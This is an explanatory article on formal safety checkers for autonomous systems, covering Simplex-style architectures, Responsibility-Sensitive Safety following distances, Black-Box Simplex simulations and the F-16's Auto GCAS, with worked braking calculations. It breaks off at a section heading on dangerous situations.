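# Formal safety checkers for planned actions in autonomous systems

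## What does a checker of planned actions do?

A formal safety checker is a component of an autonomous system that examines each action the system is about to take and allows it only if a stated safety rule will still hold afterwards. Researchers have built such checkers for road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms, and have called them safety filters, shields, run time assurance and doer/checker pairs. These checkers all address the same difficulty, which is that the part of the system that chooses actions is often a learned model or another program too complex for anyone to prove safe. A checker only has to judge actions one at a time, so it can be a much smaller program, which engineers can hope to prove things about.

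### Between the planner and the brakes

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the paper behind a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), divides a self-driving car's work into sensing, planning and acting. The literature calls this car the ego vehicle to distinguish it from the traffic around it. During sensing, perception software turns raw data from cameras, radar and similar devices into a description of the surroundings. Later stages receive this description as the state estimate, which includes each road user's position, speed and lane, and whether it is a car or a pedestrian. During planning, the planner chooses what to do next, such as changing lanes or overtaking a particular car. Acting converts that choice into commands for the brakes, engine and steering.

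The checker sits between planning and acting. Many times a second, the planner proposes an action, such as a gentle acceleration for the next tenth of a second, and the proposal goes to the checker instead of straight to the engine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the checker as a function that takes the state estimate and the proposed action and returns the single action the vehicle carries out. The function must keep the vehicle within its safety limits and, as far as those limits allow, should stay close to what the planner proposed.

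If the proposal is safe, the checker passes it on unchanged. If not, the checker may replace it with the fallback, a simple manoeuvre that the designers fixed in advance, such as braking to a stop. It may instead correct the proposal by finding the nearest action that satisfies the rule. Most existing designs either replace or correct unsafe proposals, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026). Hobbs and colleagues point out that a checker which only switches between planner and fallback can flip rapidly between the two near the limit and wear out the machinery, and that passengers would dislike a car whose only intervention was full braking. Correction gives a smoother ride but takes more computation.

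*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) distinguishes three parts of a checker: a monitor that checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, an intervention scheme that overrides the action when the monitor flags it, and the fallback.

### Two meanings of "independent"

In *DRIVE Labs*, a series of engineering posts from the chip maker NVIDIA, Ng calls the company's checker an "independent supervisor" of the car's planning and control. A checker is independent of the planner in two senses. Its design does not depend on how the planner works internally, and it keeps working when the planner is wrong. Its design does not depend on how perception works internally either, but the checker works only if perception is correct.

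The planner can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A checker called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident, count a human pilot as one kind of primary controller. *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a Carnegie Mellon University patent (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), allows the planner to fail in any way, even maliciously, because a checker downstream blocks its unsafe outputs. A bad planner then reduces availability, because the car stops or falls back on a degraded mode too often.

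The checker can also work with any perception system. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface*, a reference for programmers, specifies obstacles "from any sensor(s)" as input, so they can come from a camera or a laser scanner. But suppose the car needs 40 metres to stop, and perception reports a wall 60 metres ahead when it is only 30 metres ahead. The checker will approve a proposal to hold speed, and the car will hit the wall even though the checker's arithmetic is correct.

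Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, imagines a fast sorting program that nobody has been able to verify. A small verified routine lets the program rearrange the items of a list but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The final output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does. Unlike a car's checker, which works on a description of the road, this routine works on the list itself.

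Designers of checkers state this dependence openly. Koopman and colleagues assume that the car's model of the world contains enough information to represent every obstacle. Ng says NVIDIA's proof that no collision can occur holds only if perception and vehicle controls stay within their design margins and all other road users comply with the same rules. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn against treating the description of the world as unquestionable, since sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions inevitably affect it. A checker's value depends on the difference between the two kinds of independence, because a proof about the checker covers the planner's mistakes but not perception's.

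### A car driving at a wall

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) begins with the simplest case in the field, a car driving straight at a wall. A safety property is a statement that must be true at every moment, in this case that the car does not hit the wall. It does not cover performance, such as arriving on time or saving fuel. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) already separated safety requirements from performance requirements.

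If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second (5 m/s²), it stops after 4 seconds. Its average speed while braking is 10 metres per second, so it covers 40 metres. In general, a car with speed v and braking rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance.

If the car is instead 30 metres from the wall at the same speed, the safety property is still true, since the car has not hit anything, but a crash is certain. Hobbs and colleagues give a more extreme example, a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour. A checker therefore has to test whether the car is in the safe set, not just whether the property holds now. The safe set consists of the states from which the fallback, if started immediately, is certain to avoid a violation. For the wall, those are the states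 in which the distance is at least v²/(2b).

The safe set depends on the fallback as well as on the surroundings. If the same car could brake at 8 m/s², it would need only 25 metres to stop, and if the fallback were to steer around the wall, the safe set would have a different shape. When no simple formula exists, the checker can simulate the fallback from the current state and look for a violation along the way. Hobbs and colleagues find this more practical for complicated systems, but it relies on an accurate forecast, and forecasts become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach.

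A fallback must also end in a state the vehicle can safely maintain. Koopman and colleagues describe a car that swerves around a tree and returns to its original speed, then meets a boulder that was beyond its sensors' range when the swerve began. They propose a fallback that always ends with the car stopped. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback may end in a safe circling pattern, and a spacecraft's may end in a safe orbit. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the 747's control laws, and while the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary one can keep it stable.

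A checker can accept a planned action, replace it or correct it. In the wall example, the checker runs ten times a second, and the car is 42 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second. If the planner proposes to hold that speed, the car will be 40 metres away a tenth of a second later and will need exactly 40 metres to stop, so the checker accepts. If the planner instead proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car would be 39.99 metres away and would need 40.8 metres to stop, so the checker must intervene. A checker that works by replacement brakes at the full 5 m/s². A checker that works by correction cuts the acceleration to zero, the highest value the rule allows, and the car holds its speed for one more step. At 40 metres, either kind of checker must brake fully.

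The guarantee that the car never hits the wall holds if the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and act at once, and if the wall is where the state estimate puts it and stays there. Rules for real traffic allow for a delay before the brakes act. Because other road users move, these rules also set limits on what they may do. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) illustrates such limits with a rule for following another car, which must allow for an emergency stop by the car in front but not for a comet that strikes that car and halts it on the spot. Hasuo explains that these assumptions let the rule reduce a question about the future to one about the present. If a condition on current positions and speeds is true, and the car then carries out the prescribed response, no collision follows.

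Engineers establish such a guarantee by verification, which Hobbs and colleagues define as determining whether a system meets its requirements. For a formal checker the aim is a proof that covers every state and every proposed action the assumptions admit. Testing covers the cases that somebody actually ran. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put numbers on what that means for driving. They take the rate of fatal accidents under human drivers to be about one per million hours, and they suppose that the public will want machines to be a thousand times better. Evidence for one per billion hours would take on the order of a billion hours on the road, some 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would start the count again. Even a clean record over that distance would be weak evidence. A car that really does cause one fatal accident per billion hours still has roughly a 37 percent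 chance of getting through a billion hours without any. (The paper proves a looser bound, at least 14 percent.)

Hobbs and colleagues contrast verification with validation, which means checking whether the engineers built the right system. A proof about stopping distances, for example, can't establish whether 5 m/s² is the right deceleration to assume on a wet road.

A good checker must be permissive as well as safe. Permissiveness measures how much useful behaviour a checker allows. A checker that never let the car leave its parking space would satisfy the safety property but allow no useful behaviour. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the ideal as a filter that leaves the planner as much freedom as possible while still preventing every future failure. Cautious assumptions reduce this freedom. If the designers of the wall rule assume braking of only 2.5 m/s², the car has to start slowing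 80 metres away on every approach, even though its brakes could stop it in 40.

The developers of Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They saw unwanted interventions as a danger to the system itself, and one pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various angles and speeds and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to set their standard, which says that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still prevent a crash.

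### From Simplex to Safety Force Field

The design is older than self-driving cars. In the 1990s Sha and fellow researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture so that factories and defence systems could take in new control software while running, without an error in that software bringing down the whole operation. Simplex combines an untrusted high-performance controller with a simple safe one, and a monitor decides which is in charge. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, and Sha and colleagues invited the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the control program; the control could get better but not worse. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the architecture's later spread to deep learning and robotics. Koopman and colleagues, whose first filing dates from January 2016,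 separate "doing" from "checking". In their terms, Simplex has two doers and one checker, while their own architecture gives each doer a checker so that no doer needs to be trustworthy. In 2017 Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance technology, published RSS, whose rules aim to ensure that a car never causes a collision. The car may still be in one, because a car with traffic on all sides can't avoid a neighbour that drives into it. NVIDIA's Safety Force Field followed in March 2019, and Nistér and colleagues present it as a layer that engineers can combine with any driving software. By October 2026 Zheng and colleagues were proposing a Simplex-style layer for vehicles and robots that incorporate foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots.

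## Why can one checker guard any planner?

One checker can guard any planner because the proof that the checker works doesn't depend on how the planner behaves. The proof is a few sentences long and uses only the safe set and the fallback.

### The argument by induction

The checker runs at fixed intervals, and the system starts in the safe set. At each check, the checker works out every state that the proposed action could lead to before the next check. It accepts the action if all of these states lie in the safe set; otherwise, it runs the fallback until the next check.

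Suppose the system is in the safe set at one check. If the checker accepts the proposal, it has tested that the system will stay in the safe set until the next check. If the checker runs the fallback instead, the system begins a manoeuvre that is certain to avoid a violation from start to finish. At any point in that manoeuvre, the remainder is also free of violations, so the system is still in the safe set. In both cases, the system is in the safe set at the next check. Because the system starts in the safe set, it follows by induction that it always stays there. No state in the safe set is a violation, so the system never breaks the rule.

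The proof is the same whether the proposals come from a neural network or a random number generator. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers can change the planner without repeating the safety proof, and that the proof gets no harder as the planner grows more complex. The central theorem of RSS is one instance of this argument, in which the states the checker must consider include everything other road users may reasonably do.

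For the car driving at a wall, the test is a single inequality. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed, a the proposed acceleration, b the braking rate and T the time between checks. Before the next check the car covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aT, from which it needs (v + aT)²/(2b) to stop. The checker accepts the proposal if

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

For example, the car might be travelling at 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds. If the planner proposes full acceleration of 2 m/s², the car would cover 2.01 metres before the next check and then need 40.80 metres to stop. The checker therefore accepts the proposal only if the wall is at least 42.81 metres away.

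Now suppose the planner proposes full acceleration at every check, and the car starts 43 metres from the wall. The checker accepts the first proposal, after which the car is travelling at 20.2 metres per second with 40.99 metres to go. Accelerating again and then stopping would take 43.65 metres, so the checker brakes. It brakes at 38 checks in a row, until the car has slowed to 1.2 metres per second and there is just enough room to accelerate for another tenth of a second. The checker accepts that proposal, then brakes again. The ride would be unpleasant, but the car stops safely, 4 millimetres from the wall.

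### What can break the proof

A margin of 4 millimetres leaves no room for error, and the proof fails if any of its conditions fails.

Every action must pass through the checker. The safety proof does not cover a planner that can send commands straight to the motors or crash the computer running the checker. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a way to prevent both on a single chip. The neural networks run under Linux in one compartment, while another handles the sensors, motor commands, fallback and checker. A hypervisor, a small program that runs several operating systems side by side, keeps the two compartments separate. Some systems deliberately allow exceptions. Auto GCAS, the collision avoidance system that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot, lets pilots interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, and according to Hobbs and colleagues it must not act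 during landing or aerial refuelling.

The fallback must also be available from every state that the checker accepts. A car can brake at almost any moment, but an automatic insulin pump can't take back a dose. Its fallback can only switch the pump off, so the checker has to reject any dose that would cause dangerously low blood sugar hours later even with the pump off.

A fallback may also depend on other parts of the system. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a ground rover that must never run out of power. When the battery gets low, the mission software's fallback sends the rover back to the last power station it visited. The rover can get there only if the return trip uses no more energy than the outward trip did, which the simple navigation program guarantees but the high-performance one does not.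 When the mission software switches to its fallback, the navigation software has to switch to the simple program at the same moment. Uncoordinated checkers around each component could leave the rover stranded.

Delays must have a known upper limit so that designers can allow for the distance the car covers in that time. If the car is 40 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second and the brakes respond 0.3 seconds late, it hits the wall at about 28 kilometres an hour, so designers must add about 6 metres. They can't do this if a delay might be of any length, and neural networks running on graphics processors under Linux have highly variable delays. The checker also needs time. Dinh, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time safety assessment of trajectories for autonomous driving*, ran a checker based partly on RSS on a microcontroller made for cars. It received new traffic data and a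 new planned path every 100 milliseconds. With 30 other vehicles and a five-second path, each check took less than 40 milliseconds, and the time grew in proportion to the number of vehicles. These figures exclude the time for sending and decoding messages, and the traffic data came straight from a simulator, without perception software. A slower checker can still be safe if it leaves a larger margin. If the checker in the wall example ran once a second, it could accept full acceleration only if the car was at least 69.4 metres away.

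Finally, the model of the vehicle's motion and the state estimate must be right. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² where the checker assumes 5, the car that should stop just short of the wall hits it at about 32 kilometres an hour. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the model differs enough from reality. The usual remedy is to give the checker a range of possible motions instead of a single prediction, and to accept an action only if the whole range is safe. This protects against errors within the range, but the checker also rejects more actions that would have been safe.

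### Simplex, and how the planner gets control back

In the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, the planner is called the advanced controller, the fallback is the baseline controller, and the checker is the decision module. Engineers prove the baseline controller and the decision module correct in advance.

An action is unrecoverable if, within one time step, it would take the system to a state where the baseline controller might be unable to keep it safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, list several ways to detect such an action. If the motion is predictable, the decision module can simulate one step. If the motion is uncertain, the module can compute all the states reachable in one step. A cruder method shrinks the safe set by the furthest the system could move in one step, and hands over to the baseline controller whenever the system is outside the smaller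 set. This takes less computation but rejects many harmless actions.

In the original Simplex, an advanced controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed disabled until a person turned it back on. This approach suits a trial of new software in a factory, but a robot with a job to finish needs a rule for returning control to the planner. Returning control as soon as the planner's next action is safe can make the system switch control back and forth.

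Phan and colleagues avoid this on a simulated rover by setting two distances. The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it can stop in 0.2 metres. Another 0.2 metres of required clearance and a centimetre for gaps between the sensors bring the total to 0.41 metres. At top speed, the planner loses control if its next action would bring the rover closer than that to an obstacle. It gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which gives it several steps before another switch could happen. The larger distance affects how smoothly the rover drives but not whether it is safe, because every new proposal still has to pass the same test.

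### Black-Box Simplex

The hardest part of building a Simplex system is often proving in advance that the baseline controller is safe. Standard methods can produce a suitable controller for systems with linear equations of motion, but there is no direct method for nonlinear systems, which include most vehicles. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with a check of each backup plan at run time.

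At every step the planner proposes one command, and the baseline controller adds further commands meant to bring the system to safety. For a car, the resulting plan might be to accelerate for a tenth of a second and then brake to a stop. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the system stays safe throughout and can remain safe indefinitely afterward, as a parked car can, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, arrives late, or never arrives because a program has crashed, the module carries out the next command of the previously stored plan.

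The safety proof is again by induction, this time over plans. The decision module starts with a plan that is safe forever and replaces it only with another that is safe forever. After the system follows one step of such a plan, the remainder is also safe forever. The system therefore stays safe even if both controllers are always wrong, provided that the decision module, the model it uses for simulation and the starting plan are correct.

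Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two sets of simulations. In one, robots started at rest around a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each had to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of another. Both controllers planned by solving an optimisation problem, and the researchers made them unreliable by cutting the computation short. With seven robots, the baseline controller produced a plan at the eleventh step that would have sent two of them across each other's path. The decision module rejected it, and all seven robots got through safely using the plan from the previous step. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans, and every robot still reached its target, with no two coming closer than 1.724 units. Allowing for uncertainty means computing the full range of positions that sensor noise or disturbances could lead to, which took about 2 milliseconds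 or less on a laptop for seven robots.

The theorem covers only a decision module whose test is correct, and the test in the robot study is too weak as stated. To establish that a plan is safe for ever, the module checks that the robots keep their distance during the plan and that no two of their paths cross afterwards, as they coast in straight lines. But a fast robot could pass just behind a slow one, well within 1.7 units, without their paths crossing. This is unlikely when the robots are all heading out of the circle.

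The other simulations used a detailed model of the F-16, with 16 variables for each aircraft. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle up to 90,000 feet across, all flying towards the centre at 807 feet per second, and the planner sent each one straight across to the far side. For the baseline controller, Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Nobody had proved these networks safe, and most analysis of them had covered only two aircraft at a time. In the starting plan, every aircraft circled clockwise indefinitely. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision.

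| Aircraft | Closest approach with the neural networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | two aircraft collided | 1,500.5 feet |

The run with four aircraft tests permissiveness. The networks alone kept the aircraft safe but pushed them more than 5,000 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly much closer to their intended lines. With fifteen aircraft, the traffic formed an unprogrammed pattern something like a roundabout.

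The aircraft could come within half a foot of the limit without crossing it only because the decision module and the simulated aircraft used the same equations. Real aircraft would need wider margins and faster computing. On a laptop, the software simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it had to simulate fifteen aircraft one after another, the same laptop could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes.

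### A checker in service since 2014

The US Air Force's Auto GCAS has guarded human pilots for more than a decade. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear. The F-16's system has only this one recovery manoeuvre, which its designers could verify in advance and which pilots already knew from training.

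Before the automatic ground collision avoidance system entered service, a test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, some of them among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The system saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots between its introduction on the F-16 in 2014 and July 2020, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. By April 2022, the Air Force Safety Center had counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The most common cause of the danger was spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of which way is up. The system has been on the F-35 since 2019, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving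 automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading it on the F-16.

This is good evidence that a checker can prevent crashes in real use. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, so the system addresses the main danger. But a count of saves does not give a failure rate. Calculating one would also require the number of times an aircraft was about to hit the ground and the system did not act.

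At least one F-16 has crashed after its Auto GCAS failed. On 6 May 2023 an F-16 took off into cloud from Osan Air Base in South Korea, and 11 seconds later it lost part of its electrical power. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the power loss corrupted the aircraft's navigation data. The aircraft indicated that Auto GCAS had failed but gave no warning that the pilot's main horizon display was wrong. The pilot became disoriented, descended too low to recover and ejected with minor injuries. The impact destroyed the aircraft, which was worth 29 million dollars.

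The system is required not to act when equipment it relies on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if the navigation system misreports which way is up, a recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Shutting down is therefore the better choice, but it leaves the pilot unprotected. At Osan, one electrical fault disabled the checker and misled the pilot at the same time. A checker that shares power and instruments with the pilot or planner can fail just when they do.

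### Planners that lean on the checker

One objection to this design is that a planner may come to depend on the checker. If the checker blocks a learned planner's worst proposals during training, the planner never learns from their consequences and may keep making them.

*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan and colleagues, compares two ways of training a planner alongside a checker. The planner had to keep a simulated pole balanced, and it learned by reinforcement learning, which means it tried actions and adjusted itself according to numerical rewards. In the first method, the checker replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action, and the planner learned from the replacement as if it had chosen it. In the second, the planner received a large penalty for the unrecoverable action, and the fallback then ended the run safely. After a million training steps, the researchers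 started each planner from the same 1,000 random positions and stopped a run as soon as the planner proposed an unrecoverable action. The planners trained with replacement proposed one in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. The planners trained with penalties never did, and completed all 500 steps in every run. The result was the same for two learning algorithms, and also when the checker used random safe actions as replacements instead of the fallback's.

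The objection is therefore correct about one way of training. The safety proof still holds, since a checker would have blocked every one of those proposals. But a system whose planner proposes something unrecoverable every 15 steps is effectively controlled by its fallback, and performs only as well as the fallback does. It has also lost a layer of protection, because a fault in the checker may do no harm if the planner is usually safe by itself, but will cause an accident if the planner depends on the checker. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that a checker should add to engineers' confidence in the planner, not replace it.

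The penalty can also work after deployment. Phan and colleagues let a rover's planner continue learning whenever the fallback was in control. The planner kept proposing actions, which were simulated rather than carried out to determine the reward or penalty. The checker intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the planner about 71,000 updates. In 1,000 test runs without the fallback, the retrained planner proposed an unrecoverable action in 8, down from 100, and reached its target in 970, up from 865. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less. A similar experiment with a simulated insulin pump used a deliberately undertrained planner. The checker intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Retraining a planner while it is in use would normally invalidate any proof about it, but the proof here still holds because it never depended on the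 planner.

### A safe system that never moves

A checker can satisfy the safety proof by rejecting everything, and Mehmood and colleagues concede that this makes safety alone trivial. They also prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. Under this theorem, the system carries out the planner's command at every step if every command the planner proposes leaves some safe plan available, the baseline controller always finds such a plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

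Real components only approximate these conditions. The baseline controllers in the robot study used an optimisation method that can miss a safe plan even when one exists. The theorem also does not guarantee useful behaviour from a bad planner. With the planner that demanded full acceleration towards the wall, the system will stay 4 millimetres from the wall indefinitely, even though the checker is working correctly.

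Part of the answer is to design a fallback that does more than stop. The fallback on the simulated rover brakes, picks a safe direction at random, turns and drives that way until the planner can take over again. This gets the rover away from the obstacle, though not necessarily any closer to its target.

Progress is also harder to check than safety. If a rover must eventually visit all its targets, it never definitely fails, since it might still visit them later. With a deadline, it can fail at a definite moment. Phan, Yang and colleagues, for example, require their rover to visit every target within a set time. A checker can enforce such a deadline in the same way as a distance requirement, by handing over to the fallback while the fallback still has time to finish the task. This works only if the fallback can carry out the whole mission, which requires more than a simple manoeuvre.

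Each checker guarantees only the property that its designers wrote down. Auto GCAS prevents collisions with the ground, but this may conflict with another rule. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft with separate checkers for the terrain and for the edge of its permitted airspace. If both dangers arise at once, the system may prioritize avoiding the ground and leave the permitted airspace as a result. Auto GCAS also doesn't prevent collisions with other aircraft, which the Air Force Research Laboratory blames for about 24 percent of F-16 losses. The laboratory has developed a system to prevent both kinds of collision and flight-tested it successfully in 2017. When it reported on the project, ahead of F-35 trials planned for 2022, the system was still not in service. The software was ready, but the aircraft had no suitable data link for sharing their positions.

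## How does Responsibility-Sensitive Safety define a safe distance and a proper response?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies the ideas of a safe set and a fallback to traffic. A safe distance marks the edge of the safe set, and the fallback, called the proper response, is a set of limits on braking and steering. Because other cars move and their drivers make mistakes, RSS must first define how much bad driving a car has to allow for.

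### Never cause a collision

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars close in front, behind and on both sides, has no such action available, because it can't prevent a collision if the car on its left swerves into it. Designers could keep a car out of this position only by keeping it off every road with more than two lanes, which in practice means not driving at all. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) likewise concludes that a single car can't ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour.

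RSS therefore replaces the goal of never being in a collision with the goal of never causing one. This is possible because in most collisions one driver caused the crash and the other was merely there. The goal is modeled on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts decide case by case what counts as reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer RSS as one precise interpretation of the duty, in which a driver must be ready for the worst that others might reasonably do, but not for everything they could physically do.

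This interpretation is meant to agree with human judgement but also to allow normal driving. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust their speed would be careful, but in heavy traffic it would never get across and would hold up everyone behind it. Amnon Shashua, one of the paper's three authors, told Xconomy that merging into dense traffic takes negotiation and that a self-driving car has to be as assertive as human drivers are (*Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech*, 2018). *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively.

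The interpretation must also be easy to check. An action that looks harmless now might make a crash unavoidable ten seconds later, and a car can't search through every possible future before each decision. The definitions below are designed so that the car only needs to check its current situation.

The 2017 paper set out to formalise four common-sense rules. Its last version, from October 2018, has a fifth, and recent work such as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists all five:

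1. Stay far enough behind the car in front to stop if it brakes.
2. Do not cut in without leaving the other driver room to react.
3. Never insist on right of way when another driver fails to give it.
4. Allow for road users who may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, as long as doing so does not cause a different one.

The first, second and fifth rules cover cars travelling along the same road. The rules on priority and limited visibility need further definitions, which build on the same safe distances.

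### The distance to the car in front

Consider two cars in one lane, with the ego vehicle behind. The gap between them is safe if the ego vehicle can avoid a collision even when both cars do the worst that the rule allows:

- The front car brakes to a stop at B, the hardest braking the ego vehicle has to allow for.
- The ego vehicle takes the whole response time ρ to begin braking, and until then it accelerates at the maximum rate a.
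- The ego vehicle then brakes at only b, the least braking the rule requires of it.

Let v be the ego vehicle's speed and u the front car's. During the response time, the ego vehicle covers vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aρ. From that speed it needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop. Meanwhile the front car travels u²/(2B) before it stops, which gives the ego vehicle that much extra room. The safe distance is therefore

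d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. A wall is equivalent to a front car with u = 0. In that case the last term disappears, and what remains is the test for a car driving at a wall, with the response time in place of the time between checks.

The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions, so the proof must also rule out a collision before they stop. The proof relies on b being smaller than B, although the definition doesn't state this. Under that assumption, the ego vehicle's speed relative to the front car can only increase until the front car stops. If the ego vehicle starts slower, the gap widens at first. Once the gap begins to shrink, it keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and if it is positive at both moments, the cars never touch.

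Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b and 8 m/s² for B. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour), the ego vehicle covers 7.5 metres in the response time at its original speed and another 0.09 metres because it accelerates. It then needs 81.92 metres to stop from 25.6 metres per second, for a total of 89.51 metres. The front car stops in 39.06 metres, so the safe distance is the difference, about 50.4 metres.

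At 25 metres per second, a car covers that distance in almost exactly two seconds, which matches the "two-second rule" for human drivers that Mobileye compares the formula to. This match depends on the speeds and values chosen. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second behind a car travelling at 25, the safe distance rises to 87 metres. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 instead, it would stop in a shorter distance than the car ahead, so the formula gives a negative number and any gap is safe.

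About 39 of the 50.4 metres come from the assumption that the front car brakes twice as hard as the ego vehicle, while the response time accounts for little of the distance. Without a limit on the front car's braking, the ego vehicle would have to treat every car ahead as already stationary, and the safe distance would be 89.5 metres.

### Oncoming cars and cars alongside

A driver who hits another car from behind is usually at fault, but may not be if the car in front was rolling backwards down a hill or reversing quickly into a parking space. When two cars are moving towards each other, "front" and "rear" no longer determine who should give way, so RSS requires both to brake. The car going the wrong way along the lane must brake at rate b, while the car in its proper lane may brake more gently, at rate c.

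If the car in its proper lane has speed v₁ and the other has speed v₂, the safe distance is the sum of their two stopping distances:

d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2c) + v₂ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₂ + aρ)²/(2b).

If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the values above and c = 3 m/s² give a distance of about 206 metres. This formula adds the other car's braking distance because both cars move into the space between them, whereas the same-direction formula subtracts it because the other car is moving away.

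The sideways safe distance follows the same pattern. Both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time, then brake sideways until they are no longer drifting, and a small margin µ must still separate them. Let the sideways acceleration limit be α and the required sideways braking β. If the two cars are drifting towards each other at w₁ and w₂, the safe distance is

d = µ + w₁ρ + αρ²/2 + (w₁ + αρ)²/(2β) + w₂ρ + αρ²/2 + (w₂ + αρ)²/(2β).

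With illustrative values of α = 0.2 m/s², β = 0.8 m/s², µ = 10 centimetres and the same response time of 0.3 seconds, two cars driving straight ahead need only 12 centimetres between them. If one drifts towards the other at 1 metre per second, they need 1.12 metres.

The margin µ also allows for the slight side-to-side wandering of a moving car, which always occurs, whereas a car can keep its lengthwise speed at zero by stopping. RSS counts the sideways speed as zero if the car returns to its present sideways position before straying more than µ/2 from it.

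"Lengthwise" and "sideways" are relative to the lane, not to the direction the car is pointing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mathematically straighten each curved lane and measure sideways position as a fraction of the lane's width. A car that follows one edge of a widening lane therefore has no sideways speed, even though it is moving away from the centre line.

### Dangerous situations and the proper response

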